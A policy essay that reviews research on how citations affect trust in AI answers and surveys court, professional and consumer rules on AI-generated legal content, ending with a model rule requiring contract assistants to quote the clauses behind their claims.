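In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Some participants saw citations the software picked at random from other people's questions. The researchers write that trust rose even then, but their regression supports this only weakly. Relevant citations added 0.39 points, while random ones added about 0.13 (0.394 − 0.268), which may not be a real increase. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

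Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a stronger test with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Participants read Google's AI-written answers to questions on subjects such as inflation and vaccines, with or without references. The researchers randomly made some references valid and others broken or invented. References raised trust, and invalid ones raised it as much as valid ones. The increase was larger among people without a college degree. References also led people to click more and spend longer on the answers.

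Showing sources seems to have a modest effect on trust. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a single screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with source icons, a confidence score or neither. The format made a small difference to trust, which disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right. More worryingly, participants were poor at judging the answers by reading them. One wrong answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg for a blood pressure drug instead of 100 mg. Across the three topics, participants rated the accuracy of the correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 and of the wrong ones at 3.63.

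### Do sources help people reject wrong answers?

Trust ratings don't show what people do with a wrong answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An imaginary assistant called Theta got half of them wrong. Half of its responses included three clickable sources, all real and relevant, and half included an explanation. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

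| Theta's response | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Without an explanation, sources cut that agreement by ten percentage points and raised agreement with right answers by six. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. With an explanation, sources cut agreement with wrong answers by only six points. Contract assistants nearly always explain their answers, so the six-point cut is probably the better guide.

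Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. For every 100 wrong answers shown with sources, the results work out roughly as follows:

- In 25 cases the participant opened a source, and in 9 of those she rejected the wrong answer.
- In 75 cases she opened nothing, and in 18 of those she rejected it anyway.
- In the other 73 cases she accepted it.

Without sources, people accepted about 80% of wrong answers. Sources helped, but most of these errors remained. Even participants who opened a source, which was usually accurate, kept the wrong answer 63% of the time.

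### Telling the effects apart

A citation can make an answer more believable, help the people who open it, and falsely reassure the people who don't. Researchers can measure the effect on believability by showing the same answer with and without citations, as Li and Aral did. The invalid references they used are especially informative because a broken link cannot support an answer.

The experiment by Kim and colleagues best shows, of these, how sources affect decisions overall, because it randomly attached sources to both right and wrong answers. It can't show how much checking helps, because participants chose whether to click. Those who clicked rejected 37.0% of the wrong answers and those who didn't rejected 24.2%, but the first group may have been more careful to begin with. A better test of checking would randomly require some participants to open the source.

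To measure false reassurance, researchers would need to show one group citations that can't be opened and another group no citations, then compare how many people in each group act on a wrong answer. Warren and colleagues used source icons that nobody could open, but they asked for opinions rather than decisions.

In the study by Kim and colleagues, participants who had sources and ignored them rejected 24.2% of wrong answers, while participants without sources rejected 19.5%. So the links don't seem to have made people who ignored them easier to fool. But when Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, sources raised participants' average confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although most of those answers were wrong. A tenant who is surer of a wrong answer may be less likely to ask anyone else.

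### Links or quotations beside the claim?

Whether people check a source depends a good deal on how much effort it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data with AI suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. A quotation beside the claim saves the reader from opening a document and finding the right passage. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed asked for such quotations, and one admitted that she probably wouldn't click a link if she was in a rush.

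Putting the evidence in the same window seems to get people to open it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people saw an AI system's verdicts on eight claims and decided whether to use each verdict or do more research. Two evidence documents sat behind boxes on the same screen. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. However, the task itself encouraged checking, because participants had to decide whether to rely on the AI. The experiment also had no comparison group with external links, so the contrast with the low clicking rates elsewhere is only suggestive.

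In *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024), participants answered questions about medical notes with the help of AI summaries. In one version, hovering over a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note beside it. When the summary contained an error, the share of correct answers rose from 12.5% without the highlighting to 70% with it. When experts had verified the summary, the share rose from 75% to 90%, though that increase could be due to chance. Only 20 people completed the study, and the notes were typically about 300 words long, far shorter than a lease.

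A quotation helps readers catch an error only if it includes the words that contradict the claim. In the medical study, the highlighted passage often contradicted the summary, so the reader could see the conflict. The eTracer experiment comes closest to directly comparing links with marked passages, and marked passages beat links only when the software also marked contradicting sentences. A contract assistant that shows only the clause supporting its claim may therefore do no better than one that provides a link.

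The order of the quotations matters too. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), people verified claims by reading evidence one sentence at a time. They succeeded 94% of the time when software had ranked the sentences and 74% when it had only selected a set. With the ranking, they read an average of 2.48 sentences before deciding. If the broadband customer reads that much, she will see the repair condition in clause 4.2 when it comes straight after clause 4.1, but probably not when it comes fifth.

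### Do lawyers check more than other people?

Lawyers have a duty to check the citations they file and can face sanctions if they don't, yet some still file citations that nobody has looked up. In one case, Withers v. City of Aberdeen, the firm even had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output (Williams, 2026, *From Process to Evidence*).

Most of the evidence on lawyers' habits is self-reported. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) is based on interviews with American public defenders, one of whom said they would always check the citations in an AI tool's output. John, Singh and Panachakel surveyed 380 law students in India for *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026). Of these students, 52.6% said they only "sometimes" cross-checked AI output, although 81.6% knew that submitting invented cases could put them in contempt of court.

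Students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. Bad experiences may teach people to check, but it could also be that students who check more find more fakes. A tenant has less chance to learn this way because she may never discover that an answer was wrong. Even one bad citation that she does notice may not teach her much. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants' trust in later answers did not change significantly when they looked at a random citation.

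Time is a problem for professionals too. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) reports a survey of 203 people who review academic papers, 87.7% of whom named lack of time as an obstacle to checking citations. In the medical study, doctors typically took 10 to 25 minutes to check a summary of about 150 words and its links against the original note. Few tenants would spend that long checking one answer, and those who did would probably learn less from the check because they don't know which exceptions to look for.

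None of these studies gave lawyers and lay people the same task, so they can't show how large the gap between them is. Williams found no research on whether people who represent themselves in court can judge the quality of AI-written legal text. He argues that a useful measure of reliance must include, for each tool and task, how often people accept correct output and how often they catch errors. Kim and colleagues measured both rates for general knowledge questions, but a rule on contract advice would need them for contracts.

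### What can a safeguard expect of the reader?

Readers who check citations can catch some errors, but they shouldn't be the only safeguard. If most people don't open a source, and an invalid reference raises trust as much as a valid one, the company has to confirm that the cited text supports the claim before the customer sees it. Otherwise, the citation may increase the customer's trust in the answer more than it helps them catch errors.

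Warnings can partly substitute for checking sources. When Li and Aral highlighted the low-confidence parts of an AI's answer, people trusted the answer less. But trust also fell when they highlighted the high-confidence parts too. A contract assistant would therefore do better to warn only about claims that fail a check.

Even a reader who checks every source can miss some errors. Williams distinguishes errors present in the output, such as an invented quotation, from omissions, which a reviewer can find only by redoing the work. The broadband customer can read clause 4.1 carefully, see that it matches the claim beside it and still not know about the repair condition in clause 4.2.

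## Which existing rules already demand sources?

If most tenants and subscribers don't check citations, someone else has to check them. Courts already make people who file documents vouch for the cases they cite, professional rules make lawyers check their work, and consumer law makes businesses answer customers accurately. But none of the main rules requires an AI assistant to give a source for each claim it makes about a contract. The closest is a certificate on a British immigration form, which binds only lawyers.

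### Courts that ask whether the authorities are right

Anyone who signs a court filing in Florida certifies several things about it, such as that they have read it. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Florida, in *In re Amendments* (2026), case SC2026-0673, required signers to certify also that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The change took effect on 15 June and covers people representing themselves as well as lawyers. After hearing from the signer, a judge can punish a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The rule itself doesn't mention AI, so someone who cited a case they had made up without AI would also break it.

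Level 2 includes the requirement that a cited source exist. The court didn't explain what it meant by "accurately cited". The phrase presumably covers a wrong page number and probably a false quotation. It might also cover a real case cited for something that isn't in it, which would take the rule to level 3. Signers also represent that there are "good grounds to support the document", an older requirement that a judge could use against a signer who misdescribes a case.

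The amendment replaced local orders, and Florida's lower courts may no longer demand their own AI disclosures or certificates of accuracy. Some of the old orders went further than the amendment. In the Eleventh Circuit, Florida's state trial court for Miami-Dade County, people who used AI had to certify that they had verified "all factual assertions, legal authority, and citations", according to Jax Daily Record's *Courts have their eyes on artificial intelligence*. The difference matters for contracts because a lease is not a legal authority. If an AI tool misquoted a tenant's lease in her brief, the old certificate would have been false, but the new wording about authorities wouldn't apply, and the judge would have to rely on "good grounds".

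Ontario has an older and narrower rule. Since December 2024, a factum, the written argument a party files, has had to include a lawyer's certificate that the authorities it cites are authentic, according to Mondaq's *Amendments to Regulation 194*. The rule presumes that decisions from official sources and established legal publishers are authentic, so a lawyer can comply by finding each case in a recognised database. The certificate doesn't cover what each case decided, so the "corrected" brief in Leiske v. Kidd could have passed.

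The British form is the Upper Tribunal Immigration and Asylum Chamber's *Application for judicial review* (2026), which people use to challenge immigration decisions. A lawyer who signs it certifies that every authority in the form and its attached documents exists, can be found from its citation, and "supports the proposition of law for which it is cited" (level 3).

The Upper Tribunal (Immigration and Asylum Chamber) explained the change in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), where UK stands for an anonymous appellant. Invented authorities had increased considerably in the second half of 2025, and the old form asked lawyers to vouch only for the facts. One set of grounds cited Dzineku-Liggison, a real case that Judge Blundell had decided himself, but the citation was wrong and he hadn't held what the lawyers claimed. The grounds also cited Muhandiramge, another real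 case, with a wrong citation and for an unrelated point. Someone who searched only for the names would have found both cases and might have missed the errors.

In another case, an adviser cited a nonexistent decision called Horleston. When the judges asked Google's AI about it, they got the names of the judges who had supposedly decided it, then got different names when they reworded the question. A certificate is therefore worth little if the lawyer checks one AI system's citations by asking another.

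A lawyer who signs the form and has cited a false authority "should ordinarily expect" a referral to their regulator. The form also warns that anyone who makes a false statement without honestly believing it may face proceedings for contempt of court. The tribunal considers that a supervisor who lets a junior colleague's invented case through is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check their own work.

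An applicant without a lawyer ticks a different box, which covers the facts but not the legal authorities. Florida is stricter. A tenant there who fights an eviction without a lawyer but with a chatbot's help vouches for every case in her filing, and she faces sanctions if the chatbot made one up.

None of these certificates clearly reaches level 4, but the wording of a local rule in California might. Santa Clara County Superior Court's *General Court and Administration Local Rules* require anyone who uses generative AI for court material to review it for "accuracy and completeness" and take reasonable steps to correct errors. A brief that quotes a right but omits its exception is incomplete in the ordinary sense, though a judge might read the rule more narrowly.

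### Courts that ask whether AI was used

Other rules deal with how someone prepared a document. In the federal court for the Northern District of Texas, a brief prepared with generative AI must disclose this on its first page, under its own heading, and the judge can ask which parts the AI prepared (Yeary, 2026). That disclosure doesn't meet any of the four levels. It may prompt the judge to check the citations more carefully, but the brief could still cite invented cases.

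Some judges in the neighbouring Eastern District require both disclosure and verification. According to Sidley's *Survey of AI Rules* (2026), Judge Marcia Crone ordered in July 2026 that parties who draft a pleading with AI must disclose this and certify that they independently verified its accuracy. Judge Love's certificate covers the factual and procedural background as well as the citations. He also presumes that a party who files without a certificate is certifying that no part of the document came from generative AI, so filing an AI draft without one amounts to a false statement.

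Beyond the general duty under Rule 11, federal courts have mostly left such requirements to local rules and individual judges. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, considered and rejected a rule on AI (JD Supra, *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*, 2025). New York's state courts adopted a rule in 2026 that requires no special disclosure but makes lawyers fully responsible for verifying AI-generated content (Phillips Lytle, *New York Judges Get Fresh Guidance on AI-Generated Errors in Court Papers*, 2026).

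England and Wales may take the same approach. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, an official advisory body, decided against a general requirement for lawyers to declare their use of AI in written arguments or name the tools they used, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. Lawyers would remain responsible for accuracy under their existing professional duties. The council recommended a new practice direction that would set out the courts' approach to verification and the sanctions for misuse, but the committee that makes the civil courts' rules still has to draft it.

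Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that, under Civil Justice Council proposals, an ordinary witness would have to state that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substance of their statement. This is meant to keep the evidence in the witness's own words, which has little to do with citations. Expert witnesses would have to declare any such use of AI in enough detail for the other side to test their evidence. The council's earlier consultation paper, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), exempted uses such as transcription and spell checking from declarations. The council also called for urgent work on guidance for people without lawyers.

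### Professional duties

Court rules apply when someone files a document. If a lawyer uses AI to advise a client about a lease and the matter never reaches court, only her professional duties and the general law apply.

The American Bar Association set out its view of those duties in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. The opinion is advisory and interprets the association's model rules, but the states' own versions of those rules bind lawyers. The opinion says lawyers have to check what an AI tool produces, and how much they check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all, provided she has tried it on a smaller set, checked the results against the documents and found them accurate.

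Sampling is a sensible way to handle a thousand contracts, but it is far from checking each claim. Models' scores on CUAD varied widely by clause type, so if the lawyer's sample contained few renewal clauses, the tool could look reliable and still miss the deadline that mattered to her client.

An article in the National Law Review argues that a lawyer's good experience with a tool doesn't justify less checking, because companies keep updating models and interfaces, and past experience may not predict current reliability. It cites the opinion's own description of AI tools as "a rapidly moving target". The objection seems right for case citations, because looking up a case takes little time and citing an invented one is harmful. It is harder to apply to bulk contract review, where checking everything would remove most of the benefit of using the tool.

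In the UK, the Upper Tribunal's decision on false authorities also serves as professional guidance for solicitors and regulated immigration advisers. The panel welcomed the use of specialist legal AI by properly trained professionals, but warned that lawyers must rigorously check the output of general tools such as ChatGPT and Google's AI. The panel seems too generous to the specialist products, since the briefs in United States v. Farris came from Westlaw's CoCounsel.

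American lawyers have one duty that resembles level 4. Under Model Rule 3.3, a lawyer who knows of a binding authority that directly contradicts her client's position must tell the court about it if the other side hasn't. This is close to requiring anyone who quotes clause 4.1 of the broadband contract to disclose clause 4.2. But the rule covers law rather than contract terms, applies only before a court or similar body, and doesn't cover authorities the lawyer never found.

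All these duties fall on a person who holds a licence or signs the brief, not on the software or the company that makes it. When the broadband customer asks a chatbot whether she can leave, usually no lawyer is involved, so nobody has a professional duty to check the answer. A lawyer would be answerable for bad advice, but no general rule would require the lawyer to quote the clause behind each point.

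### Consumer law

According to the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026), a business that deals with consumers is as responsible for what its AI agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or runs the agent. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The guidance isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, but the consumer law behind it is.

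The CMA tells businesses to design their agents to respect customers' statutory rights and the terms of their contracts, and to avoid misleading people "both through what they do and do not say". Suppose the broadband provider's own chatbot tells the customer that she can leave for free if her speed is below the minimum, and quotes clause 4.1 exactly but leaves out the repair condition in clause 4.2. If she then cancels too early, the provider may still have misled her by omission. In this respect, consumer law already covers the problem that level 4 addresses, but it does not require a citation. The provider could also comply by giving a complete and correct answer that quotes nothing.

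One of the CMA's examples involves something like provenance. If a company uses an AI agent to find customers the cheapest deal, it should tell them clearly how much of the market the agent looked at, what data it searched and any particular limits on the results. A contract assistant that reports finding no router charge would need to give much the same information about its search. But the CMA wrote the example for price comparison, and its guidance has no example of an assistant that interprets another company's contract.

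The CMA also expects businesses to test their agents before launch, have people check the results regularly and fix problems quickly. That suits a provider whose chatbot answers thousands of questions about the same terms, because staff can compare the answers with the contract. It is less suited to a general assistant, which is given a different lease each time. The threat of a fine is also more likely to deter a mistake that affects many customers than a single wrong answer.

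### The EU AI Act and American state laws

The EU AI Act places few duties on consumer contract assistants. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which in the legal field include those intended to help courts or out-of-court dispute bodies research and interpret facts and law. A chatbot that explains a lease to a tenant isn't on the high-risk list. The Act requires high-risk systems to meet rules on matters such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, but even they don't have to give a source for each statement.

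The Act's transparency rules do cover the chatbot. Article 50, which began to apply in August 2026, requires the chatbot's provider to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. It also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, with exceptions, so that software can detect where it came from. Companies that make general-purpose models must also publish a summary of their training data. None of these disclosures would tell the tenant which clause an answer rests on. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties and giving existing systems longer to add the marks, but neither change would create a duty to cite.

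American states have mostly addressed disclosure and liability. A Utah law in force since May 2025 classes legal advice from generative AI as a "high-risk" interaction and requires some licensed professionals to disclose the AI in such cases. New York's Senate Bill 7263, as introduced in 2025, would make a chatbot's owner liable for advice that only a licensed professional, such as a lawyer, may give, and telling customers that they are talking to a machine would not be a defence. The bill makes no exception for answers that cite sources, so an answer that quoted clauses 4.1 and 4.2 in full could create the same liability as an invented one. A company might well stop answering questions about leases rather than improve its citations.

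| Rule | Who it binds | What they must show or do | Level reached | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida rule 2.515 | Anyone who signs a court filing | Authorities exist and are accurately cited | 2, possibly 3 | Reprimand, costs, contempt, dismissal and others |
| Ontario rule 4.06.1 | Lawyers who file factums | Authorities are authentic | Part of 2 | Left to the court's general powers |
| UK Upper Tribunal form | Lawyers who seek judicial review in immigration cases | Authorities exist, can be found and support the point | 3, for law only | Referral to a regulator, possibly contempt |
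| Northern District of Texas rule 7.2(f) | Anyone who files a brief | Whether they used generative AI | None | Up to the judge |
| State professional rules, as ABA Opinion 512 reads them | American lawyers | Checks that suit the tool and the task | None fixed | Professional discipline |
| UK consumer law, as the CMA reads it | Businesses that deal with consumers | Accurate answers without misleading omissions | No citation needed, but omissions count | Up to 10% of worldwide turnover, plus compensation |
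| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Companies that provide chatbots | The user is dealing with AI | None | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| New York Senate Bill 7263, as introduced | Chatbot owners | Keep the chatbot from giving advice reserved to professionals | None | Damages |

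## What would a workable requirement say, and what speaks against it?

No existing rule requires an AI contract assistant to cite the clause behind its advice. People who want safer AI advice disagree about whether such a rule is the right tool, and they hold four main positions.

### Four positions

The strictest position is that an assistant should give a source for every claim, so that nobody has to decide which claims matter. A remark that broadband contracts "usually last 18 months" may look harmless, but a customer could rely on it. A company that could choose which claims to source might also leave the ones it finds hard to support unsourced.

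A narrower rule would cover only consequential claims, such as those about deadlines, sums, rights and duties, because a customer might read three quotations but probably not thirty. Neither version seems to have a well-known advocate. The closest is a Colorado court subcommittee on AI and people without lawyers, which wants each principle for legal AI to map to "specific, auditable design requirements" (Colorado Judicial Branch (2026)), and either version could be such a requirement.

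Others would make companies liable for bad advice without regulating its form. Markovich (2026), in *From UPL to consumer protection, a framework for tech-enabled legal services*, argues that regulators should use existing law on fraud, negligence and false advertising to judge whether a tool misleads or harms people. She directs the Justice Technology Association, which represents companies that make such tools. Her approach lets developers look for better safeguards than citations, and adding citations to bad advice wouldn't satisfy it. However, customers have to discover the error, prove their loss and decide that it is worth suing over, when the award may be as small as the less than C$1,000 that Moffatt won from Air Canada.

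New York's chatbot liability bill, Senate Bill 7263, has narrowed considerably. Its sponsor argued that people should have "the right to seek damages" if a chatbot falsely claims to be a licensed professional (Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*). The original bill also covered advice that only a professional may give. The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), covers only impersonation. It contains no private right to sue and leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who could seek up to $15,000 a day. It probably wouldn't cover a wrong answer about clause 4.1 from a chatbot that never claimed to be a lawyer. The bill went to the Senate Rules Committee in June 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025).

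The last position is that professions and buyers should set voluntary standards. Midpage, a legal AI company that acknowledges its interest in the outcome, argued in comments on a proposed California rule that details about AI tools belong in practical guidance, which is easier to update. Law firms could also refuse to buy tools that don't cite clauses. But Williams cites a survey in which 83% of in-house legal leaders couldn't measure whether their AI spending was working, so buyers may struggle to judge what they are getting. A tenant using a free chatbot has no bargaining power.

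### The American rule on medical software

American law already links a product's legal status to whether its user can check its advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that the software is intended to let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

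The Food and Drug Administration explains how it applies this test in its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026). In one example, software that lists treatments for kidney failure can qualify if, among other things, it identifies the guidelines it uses, shows how the patient's details match their criteria and reports any missing information. In another, software that ranks depression treatments from a database of studies fails because the doctor can't get the full study reports and the software doesn't show which studies best match her patient.

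The FDA also excludes software for urgent decisions, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. It warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which can make people follow bad advice or overlook something the software didn't mention.

This exemption covers only software for professionals. Software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers still counts as a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some products. By the same reasoning, an assistant for lawyers might qualify for lighter regulation by citing the clause behind each claim, but an assistant for tenants should not, because most lay users don't open sources and few would know which clause was missing.

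The FDA's advice on what to show applies better to contracts. A contract assistant could also identify the version of its source, connect the user's facts to the clause's conditions and list what it hasn't seen. But excluding urgent questions would work badly, because a tenant whose notice is due tonight may have nobody else to ask.

### Which assistants, claims and sources?

*Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025), a white paper from the National Center for State Courts, contains draft rules for AI legal services. One would protect companies from prosecution for practising law without a licence if they registered, tested their services for accuracy and accepted liability. It exempts general-purpose models not marketed for legal use.

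Copying that exemption would leave out many of the assistants people use. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave 23 chatbot models, most of them general-purpose, situations from 65 American court cases. Their automatic classification labeled 58.4% of the 26,910 responses as giving legal advice of the kind that courts reserve for lawyers.

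A rule can also cover too much. In November 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, vetoed a bill that would have made generative AI systems warn users about inaccuracy. She objected to its "one-size-fits-all approach", which would have included artistic content (Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). A citation rule could avoid both problems by covering the task of answering a consumer's question about a particular contract. It would apply to ChatGPT when it explained a lease, but not when it wrote a story about a landlord.

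The rule should list the obvious consequential claims, such as deadlines and sums, but also cover consequential claims that aren't on the list. In a test, an independent marker should decide which claims are consequential, so that the company can't improve its result by calling an awkward claim trivial.

Only the applicable versions of the user's own contract, the documents it incorporates and the law that governs it should count as sources. A typical lease from the internet doesn't show what a particular tenant agreed to, and another chatbot's answer isn't evidence of the contract's terms or the law.

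Some valid claims can't be supported by quoting a single sentence. If a lease ends on 30 June and requires one month's notice, the assistant may need to calculate a notice deadline that the lease doesn't state. It should quote both terms and show the calculation. If it claims that the contract lacks something, it should describe how it searched. If no source settles the question, it should give the partial answer the sources support and ask for what is missing.

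### Who tests it, and what records remain?

The NCSC's draft lets a company choose between review by lawyers and its own documented quality checks, with a regulator able to audit. A citation rule should have an outside tester choose questions the company hasn't seen. Williams adds that results should be specific to a task and a version of the tool.

Neither source sets a sample size. If 15 of 300 answers (5%) fail, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. With 50 failures in 1,000 answers, the range narrows to about 4% to 6.5%. A sample of 300 would therefore be enough to identify a bad assistant, but not to reliably rank two decent ones. The sample should include extra questions about rare, expensive problems, such as renewal deadlines, and some questions whose answers depend on a missing document.

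Testers can use invented contracts and donated ones. Williams also proposes test tools that organisations can run on their own confidential documents.

Records of real conversations are harder to handle because, as Escher and colleagues point out, chatbots don't owe users a lawyer's duty of confidentiality. A company could keep the model version, clause numbers and check results, plus a digital fingerprint of the contract, a short code that changes if the file does. The customer would keep the contract and the full answer. In a dispute, she could produce the file, and the fingerprint would confirm that it was the same one. But the company would find it harder to study its past mistakes.

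### A model rule

A rule based on these choices might read:

1. This rule applies to any company that offers the public an AI assistant, whenever the assistant answers a consumer's question about a particular contract.
2. For any claim about a right, duty, deadline or sum, and any other claim that could change what the consumer does, the assistant must quote the words it relies on and identify the document, version and clause.
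3. The quoted words must support the whole claim. If the claim also depends on an inference, the assistant must show that step.
4. Beside the claim, the assistant must quote any other term or law that could change the answer for this consumer, and name any document it needed but did not have.
5. If the assistant says that a contract lacks a term, it must describe its search instead of quoting.
6. If the sources do not settle the question, the assistant must give the part of the answer that they support and ask for what is missing. It must not refuse the whole question on that ground.
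7. An independent tester must mark a sample of answers every year and after any major change. The company must publish the rates of unsupported claims, missing qualifications, irrelevant quotations and needless refusals.
8. The company must keep a record of the sources and checks behind each answer. It may keep the contract only if the consumer agrees.
9. Compliance is no defence to a claim for bad advice.

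The table applies the rule to the customer who uploads her broadband terms and asks, "My broadband is slow. Can I leave for free?"

| Answer | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, see clause 4.1" | Fails | It quotes nothing, and clause 4.1 supports only a narrower claim |
| "You can leave for free if your speed is below the guaranteed minimum", quoting clause 4.1 | Fails | It omits the repair condition in clause 4.2 |
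| The same answer, with clause 4.2 in a list of notes at the end | Fails | The condition is not beside the claim |
| "I can't advise on contracts. Please see a solicitor" | Fails | The terms support a useful partial answer |

This answer would pass:

> Under the terms you uploaded, dated 1 March 2026, you may be able to end the contract free of charge. Clause 4.1 allows this "if the speed falls below the guaranteed minimum", but "only if the customer has reported the fault and the provider has left it unrepaired for 30 days" (clause 4.2). Your guaranteed minimum is "the minimum speed stated in the order confirmation" (clause 1.3). I haven't seen that document, and if it conflicts with these terms, "the order confirmation prevails" (clause 9.2). Could you upload it, and tell me your speed and when you reported the fault?

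The rule would block some helpful remarks. If the assistant added "otherwise you will have to pay a fee", its answer would break the rule, because none of the five clauses sets a fee. The assistant could still suggest that she check for a fee before cancelling.

### Would it reassure people falsely?

References can raise trust even when they are invalid, so a rule that puts quotations in every answer may make the remaining errors more convincing. The Colorado subcommittee worries that polished AI answers could lead people to "forgo human help they urgently need". The model rule reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, by making the company, not the customer, responsible for checking that the quotations support the answer. If an assistant fails on 5% of answers, those answers will look as well sourced as the rest. Regulators could at least stop companies from advertising a passing score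 as proof that each answer is correct.

### Would people without lawyers get less help?

This is the most serious objection, because many people have no realistic alternative. The NCSC cites a survey in which 66% of Americans had at least one legal problem over four years, and only 49% of those problems were resolved. Markovich (2025) says in *Scaling Justice* that 92% of low-income people get no legal help or too little. She wants regulators to show with data that a tool causes harm before they restrict it.

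The law lecturer Oliver Roberts made a related argument against the original New York bill in Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026). He predicted that companies would disable anything close to legal help, which would hurt people without lawyers most. He was objecting to liability for giving advice at all, whereas a citation rule allows advice and regulates how the assistant supports it. But refusing to answer is still the easiest way to avoid an unsupported claim, so the model rule bans blanket refusals and makes companies publish how often their assistants refuse needlessly. In the lease study, source checks cut serious failures without reducing accuracy, which suggests that assistants can give safer advice without giving less of it.

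Escher and colleagues respond to the access argument by saying that it isn't enough to assert that chatbots are "better than nothing". Lawyers who reviewed their transcripts found incomplete, misleading and sometimes dangerous advice. The researchers want authorities to enforce consumer protection law and the existing limits on who may practise law. However, only four lawyers took part, reviewing ten conversations each, and the study didn't compare chatbot users with people who had no help. The evidence on the other side is also thin. Utah has let companies test new legal services under supervision since 2020, and the NCSC reports little evidence of harm, but none of the participating companies had used advanced generative AI to provide those services.

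In September 2025 Colorado's attorney regulator adopted a policy of not prosecuting some legal-help tools for unauthorised practice, according to IAALS, a legal reform institute. As a middle course, a state could offer that protection to companies that follow a citation rule, while leaving them liable for bad advice. This would give companies a reason to keep answering contract questions.

An American rule might also face a free-speech challenge, one of Hochul's concerns about the warning bill. The case law is unsettled. Upsolve, a non-profit, won an injunction that let trained non-lawyers advise people facing debt claims, but a federal court has since upheld New York's restrictions (Getman (2026), in *Federal Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law*). Markovich points to a recent Supreme Court decision, *Chiles v. Salazar*, that protected professional speech.

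### Could small developers afford it?

Automated checks cost cents per answer, but expert marking is expensive. At the pace Taranukhin and Shwartz assumed for their proposed test, marking 300 answers would take 150 to 300 hours, and a start-up would have to pay as much for it as OpenAI would.

A regulator could run one shared test and charge companies according to their size. North Carolina already caps the registration fee for online legal document services at $100 initially and $50 a year after that. But low fees would leave taxpayers or larger companies to pay for marking the test.

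Vague duties can also be expensive. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) says the disclosure demands in the FDA's 2022 guidance seemed "virtually impossible to meet". Publishing worked examples, as the FDA does, would help small companies see what they have to build.

### Would assistants pad their answers?

An assistant could avoid missing a relevant clause by quoting half the contract. The FDA tells developers to avoid "information overload" by putting the most relevant information first, and the model rule counts irrelevant quotations against the company. But that gives companies a reason to leave out a clause that only might matter, so testers should penalise a missing condition more heavily than an unnecessary quotation. They could also show answers to ordinary customers and ask them what they would do next. An answer has failed if many of them would cancel before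 the 30 days were up, even if it includes clause 4.2.

### What if good advice depends on judgement?

The lawyers in the audit by Escher and colleagues were more concerned about chatbots failing to ask questions than about missing citations. When users asked how to stop the forced sale of their home, several chatbots suggested options such as bankruptcy. A foreclosure lawyer said the most important step was to understand the owner's finances and whether a delay would help, for instance by giving them time to sell for a higher price. The advice would still have been poor even if every claim about bankruptcy had been perfectly cited.

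The broadband customer faces a smaller version of this problem. She may have the right to leave, but moving her router might fix the fault, and a new provider might use the same slow line. She can't learn from the contract whether leaving is a good idea. The model rule requires the assistant to ask for facts that the contract's conditions depend on, but not what she wants or what else she could try. A tester could also grade whether the assistant asks about those things, but that would mean judging the quality of the advice as a whole, which is much harder to standardise than checking a quotation.
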